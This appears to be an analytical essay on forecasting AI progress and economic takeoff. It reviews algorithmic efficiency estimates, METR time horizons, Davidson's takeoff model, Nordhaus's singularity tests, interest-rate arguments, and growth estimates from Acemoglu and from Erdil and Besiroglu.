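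The data are also sparse enough to produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate of progress continued for a year, algorithms would improve about 240-million-fold. Statistical models avoid results like this by making stronger assumptions, which can be wrong. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

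Another difficulty is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. According to Tadepalli, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6, or about 9% a year, does not depend on scale. Most of the rest came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. However, their experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large. If the pattern holds, a model that multiplies compute by software efficiency can fit the past well and still overstate progress on a fixed supply of chips.

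*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The first is for training compute, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the price of running open models. Their agreement offers little reassurance, because these quantities could easily diverge.

### Time horizons

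The table combines METR's published 50% time horizons, including those in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The GPT-2 value comes from an older set of tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
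| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The estimated trend depends on the starting year. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 196 days (95% interval 162 to 223), which is growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Counting only from 2023, it doubled every 131 days (107 to 161), or about 7-fold a year, and counting from 2024, every 89 days, or about 17-fold a year. A forecaster who starts the trend in 2024 therefore gets much earlier dates from the same data than one who starts it in 2019.

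*METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It predicts this slowdown because companies could expand reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) very quickly while it used little of their compute, but cannot do so once it takes up a sizable share.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days for the same AI models. In March, METR corrected its statistical method (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*), which cut recent estimates, such as the original 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, by up to 20%. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut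 equals about six weeks of progress, so this correction affects forecasts less than the choice of starting year does.

METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model, and few of its tasks are that long. Tadepalli finds that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it puts at eight hours or more. The other lengths are researchers' estimates. No measured length exceeds 18.5 hours, so a horizon of 50 hours would be an extrapolation.

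These data are only a weak test of the timelines model behind AI 2027. That model assumed that the 80% horizon would have an initial doubling time of 4.5 months from early 2025, which would either stay constant or shrink by 10% with each doubling. Over twelve months, the horizon would grow 6.3-fold in the first case and 7.7-fold in the second. In the roughly one year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, it grew only about fourfold, from 15 minutes to about an hour, while the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold. The change of tasks also makes this comparison rough. A year of data therefore can't show which curve is right, even though the two imply very different dates.

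### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on *GPT-6 Astra* give the scores of the leading models. The top score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points in the first 21 months and 25 in the next 21.

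The starting point also matters here. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for a record time. A trend that starts in 2024 looks faster than one that starts with GPT-4 because it leaves out the long wait for a better model.

The index also provides a rough check on how fast effective compute has grown. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. At that rate, the recent gain of 14 points a year corresponds to about ninefold annual growth in effective compute. Algorithms would have improved only twofold if training compute grew 4.5-fold, but would account for nearly all of the ninefold increase if training compute hardly grew. The 6.5-point estimate may be too high because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms. If so, effective compute grew faster than ninefold a year.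 Without training compute figures for recent models, we can't tell from the index how fast algorithms improve.

### What new data do to the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's settings for the years before investment surges differ widely from the measurements.

| Growth per year | Davidson's 2023 settings | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute of the largest training run | 2.7-fold | 4- to 5-fold until 2024 |
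| World's AI computing capacity | 1.5-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Software efficiency | 1.4-fold | 3-fold on the usual estimate, perhaps 10-fold |
| Effective compute of the largest run | 3.7-fold | 14-fold, or 45-fold with the higher software estimate |

With Davidson's settings, the Full Takeoff Model put AGI at around 2040, and the median in his simulations was 2043. The AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for faster growth in compute and algorithms moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The project also reports that GATE gives a date of 2034 for AGI when run with its median inputs.

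A simple calculation shows why the date moves so far. The largest training run that Davidson cited, from about 2022, used 3×10^24 FLOP, and his central requirement for AGI is 10^36. Starting from 2022, effective compute would reach that requirement in about 2042 if it grew 3.7-fold a year, 2032 at 14-fold and 2029 at 45-fold. The calculation leaves out AI's help with research, which would make the dates earlier, and the limited share of the world's chips that one training run can use, which would make them later.

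The new dates still depend on the requirement of 10^36 FLOP, which can't be tested with growth rates. After four years of 14-fold growth a year, effective compute would be about 10^29 FLOP, below the 10^30 at which Davidson's central settings let AI do 1% of cognitive tasks. At 45-fold growth a year, it would be about 10^31, enough for AI to do several percent of them. Comparing these figures with the share of tasks that AI can do would test the requirement, but nobody has measured that share across the economy.

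### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 included numerical predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares them with what happened and concludes that, overall, progress on the quantitative metrics was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so twelve months brought the progress that the scenario had expected in about eight. The forecasters later put the pace at about 75%.

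If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the 23 months between the scenario's publication and its superhuman coder become 35, and the coder arrives in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. At 75%, the coder arrives in late 2027. Both dates are earlier than Lifland's own median, which was 2030 when the scenario came out, so falling behind the scenario doesn't show that his forecast was too early.

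The combined figure also depends on how the forecasters treat metrics with a wrong starting value. One such metric is how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, because METR's trial showing that AI had slowed developers down had not yet come out. By late 2025, the speed-up had grown to about the level the forecasters had originally estimated for the start of the year, so compared with their original numbers it seemed not to have grown. They think this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh.

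The 65% grade covers a period in which people still did most of the research, so it is weak evidence of how fast automated research would go. We therefore shouldn't apply it to the rest of the scenario and conclude that takeoff will take about one and a half times as long.

### What a good fit can test

A model with no feedback loop could fit the data since 2023 as well as the models that have one, because the loop has had little effect so far. If AI makes software progress 1.2 times as fast and software accounts for half of all progress, total progress is only 10% faster. The 95% interval for METR's doubling time since 2023 extends about 20% either side of the estimate, so a 10% effect could easily go unnoticed.

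The faster progress since 2024 does not confirm the feedback loop either. Models with feedback predict acceleration, but so would a model in which companies spend more or find a better way to train AI. Reinforcement learning for reasoning spread in the same period, and the Anthropic researchers behind recent gains said that AI had not helped them significantly.

GATE is a partial exception because it greatly overestimates today's investment, which is evidence against its equations as well as its inputs. In Davidson's model, by contrast, a user can correct the growth of spending without changing the equations for research.

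A better test of the feedback loop would be a period in which AI took over more research while growth in staff and chips slowed. If software progress kept its pace, that would be evidence for a strong loop, while a slowdown would point to bottlenecks. Outsiders would need company data to distinguish the two. On 5 November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, but Globaia reports that its conclusion is a subjective estimate for one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

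## Do macroeconomic data show an approaching singularity?

If explosive economic growth were approaching, public statistics should show signs of it, even if companies kept their research records private. The economist William Nordhaus looked for these signs in productivity, income shares and capital, while Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked in interest rates. By late 2026, neither approach had given a clear sign of explosive growth, though both could miss it if it were only a few years away.

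### Nordhaus's argument from cheap computers

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which had circulated in draft since 2015, Nordhaus (2021) asks whether cheap computing could make the whole economy accelerate. He argues that computers keep getting cheaper, so firms use more of them. Output growth is roughly the sum of each input's growth weighted by its share of income, so total growth speeds up if the fastest-growing input also takes a rising share.

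As in the task model, machines' share of income rises as they become more plentiful only if the elasticity of substitution (σ), here between machines and labour, is above 1. The same condition applies to consumers choosing between information goods and other goods. When the price of information goods halves, people spend a larger share of their budgets on them only if they buy more than twice as much.

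*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation from the paper. In it, labour is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up, so the model doesn't require AI that does research.

The table shows a simpler version in which effective capital (the number of machines times their quality) grows by 12% a year, labour is constant, and machines' share of income starts at 40%.

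| Year | Machines' share, σ = 1.25 | Output growth, σ = 1.25 | Machines' share, σ = 0.8 | Output growth, σ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 4.8% | 40% | 4.8% |
| 25 | 55% | 6.6% | 24% | 2.9% |
| 50 | 69% | 8.3% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 88% | 10.6% | 3% | 0.4% |

In a fuller model, extra output is also invested in more machines. With σ at 1.25, the early decades would look fairly ordinary, but growth would eventually pass 12% and keep rising without limit.

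### The tests and what Nordhaus found

A forum thread on the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six tests.

| Measure | What would count as a pass | What Nordhaus found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity growth | Speeding up | Slowing down |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Rising by about half a point a year, so roughly 100 years away |
| Price of capital goods | Falling fast | Falling fairly slowly, apart from computers |
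| Capital per unit of output | Rising | Slowly falling |
| Information's share of capital | Rising until it dominates | Rising, but more than 100 years away |
| Wage growth | Speeding up | Slowing down |

The wage test is compatible with a shrinking labour share. In the simple model above, wages grow 0.8 times as fast as output (1/σ), so wage growth speeds up when output growth does.

Only the two share tests suggest an approaching singularity, and both put it about a century away. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a similar estimate from the paper, that growth will take 100 years or more to reach 20% a year.

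Extending a trend for a century is a weak way to predict when a singularity would happen, because a singularity would break the trend. One participant in the thread also thought Nordhaus used too little data from too short a period, and a model with overly strong assumptions about technology. They still took the results as evidence against an early singularity, and would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50% based on economic arguments of this kind.

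A low estimate of σ from past data does not rule out a singularity, because capital and labour may become better substitutes later. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve as data accumulates. In the model, more data or more capital alone yields only finite growth, but each increases the value of the other, and together they make output infinite in finite time. This can happen even if capital and labour are poor substitutes at first, because machines can fully replace people within each task and eventually become productive enough for this replacement to dominate.

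### The American data in 2026

US productivity growth has picked up since Nordhaus wrote. Hourly output outside farming rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, but Mutikani warns in the Reuters report *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that quarterly figures are volatile.

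The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports, from the same release, that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Growth has therefore sped up, as Nordhaus's first test requires, but only to close to its long-run average of about 2%.

Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to productivity growth in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that productivity rose about 2.7% that year. Revised figures showed that employers had added only 181,000 jobs while the economy kept growing, and Brynjolfsson argued that earlier investment in AI was starting to pay off. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article published in The Nightly, estimates 1.9% for the same year. It adds that output has outgrown employment by at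 least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so a gap of that size needs no new explanation.

Data revisions also affect measured productivity growth. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing output. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That increase accounts for more than a quarter of the improvement over the previous business cycle.

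Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If it fell by half a point a year, it would still take about a century to reach zero, so the record low hardly changes Nordhaus's date. Wages show no sign of acceleration either. Real hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year, half as fast as productivity.

Investment in computing is the clearest change, but it is hard to interpret because building data centres raises GDP even if the AI automates nothing. Jason Furman of Harvard estimated that data centres and similar investment accounted for about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Nightly. Nordhaus's mechanism requires computers to make up a growing share of the capital stock and earn a growing share of income. Their share of the capital stock has grown, but in Jones and Tonetti's data their share of income has fallen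 since the late 1990s.

### A monthly version of the tests

Brynjolfsson's group at Stanford now runs its own version of Nordhaus's tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of economic indicators on 10 June, and its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates twelve of them every month. The tracker keeps the tests of productivity, capital's share and information capital, but leaves out substitutability because timely estimates are hard to obtain and interpret.

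The lab also leaves out capital per unit of output, because it disagrees with Nordhaus about which way the ratio would move. Firms may first accumulate machines that add little output, which raises the ratio. But once machines no longer need workers, each should produce more and more, which lowers the ratio. The falling ratio that Nordhaus counted against a singularity is therefore ambiguous.

For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates how the series would have varied afterwards if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A recent value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95% counts as strong evidence. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

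| Rating | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

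If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the twelve series would be rated mild or strong by chance. Six were, but several of those measure nearly the same thing. Both series rated strong were already rising before modern AI. Because the method assumes a flat trend after 2010, a series can be rated strong just because it kept rising. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

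One of the neutral results that bears directly on takeoff models is the lab's estimate of how much of each dollar spent on electronics becomes income for owners of capital, counting every supplier down the chain. If the share were 100%, machines would be making more machines with no paid labour. The share is flat or slightly falling, so there is no sign yet that chip production is becoming able to sustain itself without workers.

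### What interest rates should do

Unlike productivity figures, which describe the past, interest rates depend on what people expect. In *AGI and the EMH* (the efficient market hypothesis, that prices already reflect what investors know), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people who expect transformative AI soon would be less willing to save. People who expect to be much richer gain little from an extra dollar later, and people who fear extinction think they may not live to spend it. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates.

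Economists call the underlying formula the Ramsey rule:

1 + r = (1 + ρ)·(1 + g)^η

Here r is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) and g is the growth rate of consumption. As in GATE, ρ is the discount rate and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. To see where the rule comes from, suppose η is 1 and a person will consume 30% more next year. An extra dollar will then be worth 1/1.3 times as much to them as it is today. Lending a dollar today is worthwhile only if the repayment makes up for both that loss and the year's wait. If ρ is 1%, the repayment must be at least 1.3 × 1.01, or about $1.31.

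| Expected growth | Real interest rate, η = 1 | Real interest rate, η = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 30% | 31.3% | 70.7% |

Fear of extinction has a similar effect. With growth at 2% and η at 1, a 10% chance of dying during the year raises the required interest rate from 3.0% to 14.5%.

Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the theory. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that they compared countries and found higher long-term real rates where people expected faster growth. This supports a link between expected growth and real rates at ordinary growth rates, but there has never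 been a country where people expected 30% growth.

How much do low rates rule out? Suppose growth is 2% for 20 years and may then jump to 30% for ten. With ρ at 1% and η at 1, a 30-year bond would have to pay the following real return:

| Chance investors give to the jump | Real return per year |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only a third of a percentage point to long-term interest rates. A long-term bond is worth most to investors if growth stays slow, because they will then need the money, so its price depends mostly on that case. A 10% chance of extinction before the bond matures adds about the same amount. Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but only weak evidence that they give it no chance.

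### Rates in 2026 and the objections

Stanford's tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. It rated this neutral in June and mild in July, when it described rates as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution". Short-term rates are much lower than the model predicts they would be if people expected an immediate explosion. The Federal Reserve kept its main rate at 3.75–4.00% in late October 2026. The official pay figures imply consumer price inflation of about 3.5%, so the real rate was barely above zero. But the central bank sets that rate in response to inflation and employment, so it is a poor guide to expectations about AI.

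Even a large rise in long-term interest rates would not be conclusive evidence that investors expect explosive growth. Governments and companies building data centres can push rates up by borrowing more, since they compete for the same savings, while demand for safe assets can hold rates down. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers can study market movements around particular events. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a study by Andrews and Farboodi that found statistically robust effects of AI releases on financial markets. Investors evidently react to news about AI, but this does not show that they expect explosive growth.

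Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less useful, but new goods might not. If AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save eagerly to afford them. With an effective η of 0.2, growth of 30% would require a real interest rate of only 6.4%.

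People might also save to gain control of automated labour. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households compete for wealth because those that are richer when the technology arrives control more of that labour. They therefore accept a lower productive return on capital. Interest rates on one-year loans still rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The model uses published AI forecasts. Actual rates are not that high, which suggests that most investors don't share those forecasts or don't expect wealth to bring that advantage.

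Or investors may be wrong, a possibility Chow and colleagues leave open. Anyone who believes this can bet on higher rates, but the bet can lose money for years before it pays off, so a few well-informed investors may not be able to move the market. Corporate spending already suggests faster expected growth than bond prices do. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that in Wachter and Wachter's model, the investment plans of five technology companies imply average growth of 7% instead of 2%. Under the Ramsey rule with η at 1, people who expected 7% growth would want a real return of about 8%. The investment plans can coexist with current bond prices in the model because it lets companies raise money from the rest of the world at a required return that doesn't rise with their investment.

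### How early would a warning come?

Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and its contribution doubles every year. It would add 1.6 points after four years and 12.8 after seven. The two estimates of productivity growth in 2025 were 0.8 points apart, so the effect would probably not be noticeable before the fourth year. That leaves three years of warning before the contribution reaches 12.8 points, or one year if it doubles every four months. Stanford's tracker averages each series over a year, which would use up much of a one-year warning.

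Publication delays make this worse. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 came out five weeks after the quarter ended, and revisions can continue for more than a year. AI 2027 forecasts 13 months between a superhuman coder and superintelligence, enough time for only about four quarterly reports. Most of the acceleration in those months would also happen inside an AI company, and might not affect national output until it was nearly over.

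A slow explosion is no easier to recognise than a fast one. On Jones and Tonetti's slower path, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether it later explodes or collapses, so no test based on growth rates could distinguish the two outcomes this century.

Income shares could give an earlier and clearer signal. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP growth reaches 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. (The paper's measure starts higher than the official 53%.) This fall of nearly four points a year is more than seven times the pace in Nordhaus's data and would be hard to miss even after one year. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030, which ordinary revisions and fluctuations could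 hide.

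## Why do most macroeconomists predict much less growth?

Most macroeconomists expect something close to the modest scenario from Korinek, Jones and colleagues, and some expect far less. Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the best-known low estimate, which takes one line of arithmetic to calculate.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of an economy's costs, and new software halves the cost of bookkeeping. The economy can then make everything it made before with 1% fewer resources, so the same workers and machines can produce about 1% more. In general:

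productivity gain ≈ share of GDP affected × average cost saving

The theorem assumes efficient markets and is accurate only for small changes, because a large change alters the shares themselves.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break the calculation into four inputs. AI can speed up tasks that make up 19.9% of GDP. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks. Where they use it, AI cuts labour costs by 27%, and labour accounts for 57% of the value of the work. This gives:

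0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

Total factor productivity (TFP) is therefore 0.7% higher after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. (Acemoglu's figure is 0.66%.) The result is low mainly because the first two inputs imply that AI affects only 4.6% of the economy in a decade.

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula with different inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

This is nearly ten times as much, or 0.68 points a year. The larger exposed share makes the most difference, tripling the result. The share of profitable uses roughly doubles it, and the larger cost saving raises it by another half. Their 60% for the exposed share comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and it counts tasks without weighting them by GDP, so it is open to dispute. Their higher share of profitable uses is easier to defend. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the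 prices of the time, and using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, the same study suggests a share of about 50%.

### Newer inputs and other methods

All these inputs date from 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports that Claude cut the time per task by about 80% in a sample of 100,000 conversations. Replacing the 27% saving per task with 80% raises Acemoglu's gain from 0.7% to 2.1% over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's from 6.8% to nearly 14%.

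But Claude itself estimated those times, and people tend to bring it tasks they expect it to be good at. Anthropic calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company roughly halved that estimate after accounting for the tasks Claude fails at.

Economists at the OECD have also raised their estimate. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP a year. The blogger himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か?*, quotes a later version that gives 0.3 to 0.9. Haskel and Corrado report that published estimates for labour productivity range from 0.12 points a year (Acemoglu's) to 3.5.

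Methods that don't add up gains task by task give similar estimates. Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with electricity in 1920s Europe, which suggests 1.3 extra percentage points of growth a year, and with the American computer boom around 2000, which suggests 0.8. MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation* describes Jonathan Haskel's calculation from investment in software and other intangible assets, which has a central estimate of up to 1 point for the United States and 0.3 for Europe.

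In Aghion and Bunel's account, the extra growth ends once the whole economy has adopted AI. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of gain to the light bulb, which left output per hour permanently higher but raised growth only while people were installing it. They call AI's effect on innovation a "crucial open question". Aghion and Bunel leave that effect out, although Aghion helped develop the theory in which automated research can make growth explode.

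### The case for explosive growth

In their review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023, revised 2024), Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would happen if AI could replace people at most or all tasks. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, and give three reasons to expect it.

The main reason to expect much faster growth is that AI would let investors buy more labour as well as more machines. Today, investment can double the number of machines but not the number of people. With labour's weight in production at 0.7, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 23%. If AI can stand in for workers, investment can double both, which doubles output. Research adds to this, because doubling cumulative research input across the US economy raises productivity by about 25%, a return of 0.32. Doubling machines, labour and cumulative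 research input therefore gives about 2.5 times the output, which funds an even larger expansion next time.

Growth accelerates in this model if 0.32 plus the exponent on the inputs that investment can expand is above 1. Machines alone have an exponent of 0.3, so the total today is 0.62. AI workers could raise the total to as much as 1.32. Growth could therefore explode even though the return to research is far below the level that software would need to keep accelerating on fixed chips.

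Their next argument does not depend on technological progress. They estimate that a digital worker as efficient as a human brain would cost about $15,000 in chips and electricity. At that price, the economy in their model grows by 30% a year if people save a fifth of their income. If the brain's work takes ten times as much computation, which they consider possible, people would have to save all of their income.

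The $15,000 seems too low because it covers only one year of computing, while the cost in the model is for a worker that lasts for years. Erdil and Besiroglu's chip figures imply about $37,500 over three years, which raises the required saving rate to about 38%. But they expect chip prices to halve every two and a half years, which would bring the cost back down to $15,000 in just over three years.

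Their last argument uses the ceiling from the task model. If people keep 10% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, automation can raise output at most a hundredfold. Output growing at 30% a year would take about 17 years to rise that much, so a faster transition would mean explosive growth, even if growth then returned to normal. They consider this argument weaker than the others, partly because it assumes almost unlimited AI labour. They estimated that all the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million digital workers.

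### The nine objections

The last column of the table gives Erdil and Besiroglu's view of how likely each objection is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation will restrict AI | The gains are too large for worldwide restrictions to last | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | Energy use could grow a thousandfold and built-up land nearly a hundredfold | Unlikely |
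| Automation will be slow | It should take 40 years at most, and the last tasks add the most | Unlikely |
| AI won't reliably do what people want | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | GDP estimates have shown little systematic bias | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More digital workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
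| People prefer goods and services from humans | This probably covers only 5–10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits growth | The limits are several orders of magnitude away | Very unlikely |

Nine objections can together cast serious doubt on explosive growth even if each one probably fails. Suppose an objection rated "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth has a 15% chance of doing so, and one rated "very unlikely" has a 5% chance. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevents it would be only 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent, because very capable AI would help overcome several bottlenecks at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly everything, and that a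 probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. In 2021, Davidson estimated the probability at 30% under a similar condition.

Their argument about regulation is one of the weaker ones. They point out that Britain failed to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad, because workers smuggled out machines and blueprints until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. But a rule that a licensed doctor must approve every diagnosis is much easier to enforce than an export ban, since it only has to bind hospitals at home. Many such rules together could reserve a large share of tasks for people.

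Erdil and Besiroglu also draw different conclusions from the same numbers. They accept, when discussing unreliable AI, that growth might not explode if people kept 25% of tasks and σ were about a third. But when discussing human preferences, they note that output would still rise eightfold with those numbers, which is explosive if it happens quickly enough. An eightfold rise takes eight years at 30% a year, so whether growth is explosive depends on how fast tasks are automated. They call this value of σ conservative, yet Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range from studies of how easily machines replace workers, not how easily one task replaces another.

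### Five assumptions that separate the forecasts

Acemoglu estimates the economic effect of AI like that of 2023 over ten years, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider the effect by 2100 of AI that can replace people, so someone could accept both results. The table changes one assumption at a time in a low case and a high case to show what separates them. The low case is Acemoglu's calculation. In the high case, AI takes over 90% of all tasks within ten years, σ is 0.5 and machines are plentiful, so output rises a hundredfold.

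| Assumption | Low case: total gain over ten years | High case: growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.7% | 58% |
| What AI can do | 10% if it can help with every task and saves 80% of labour costs | 15% if it can do only half of all tasks |
| Whether AI automates research | 9% if AI doubles research effort | 60% if AI doubles research effort |
| How easily tasks replace one another | 0.7% to 1.0% for any σ from 0 to 2 | 39% if σ is 0.3 |
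| How fast firms adopt AI | 3% if they use it for every exposed task | 12% if automation takes 40 years |
| Physical inputs and rules | 0.35% if rules forbid half the uses | 38% if rules reserve another 10% of tasks for people |

(The research row assumes that productivity would otherwise grow by 1% a year, that the return to research is 0.32 and that extra researchers don't duplicate work.)

AI's capabilities have a large effect on growth in both cases. Making tasks harder to substitute for one another has almost no effect in the low case, because AI affects too little of the economy for bottlenecks to matter, but it lowers annual growth by 19 percentage points in the high case. After capability, research is the biggest omission from Acemoglu's calculation. Doubling research effort hardly changes growth in the high case, though an economy growing that fast would probably multiply its research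 effort many times over.

Slow adoption lowers growth the most in the high case, even though output eventually reaches the same level. Conventional forecasts also depend on the speed of adoption. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) quotes OECD estimates that AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if adoption is slow, and up to 1.3 points if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and also becomes more capable.

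Acemoglu's formula also multiplies the assumptions together. If AI could help with every task, firms used it for all of them and labour costs fell by 80%, the formula would give 46% instead of 0.7%. A change that large is well outside the range in which Hulten's theorem is accurate.

### What economists forecast for very capable AI

Most surveys of economists don't specify how capable AI will be, so a low growth forecast may just mean that the respondent expects weak AI. The Clark Center's panel of leading economists, for example, mostly agreed that AI would raise productivity but was unsure by how much. To separate expectations about AI progress from expectations about its effect on growth, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners asked people for their overall growth forecast and then for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026,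 *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. The table shows median forecasts for annual US GDP growth.

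| Group | 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Forecasters with a record of accuracy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts' median is far below 30%. Economists most often explained their forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Their median range for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress ran from 1% at the 10th percentile to 7% at the 90th.

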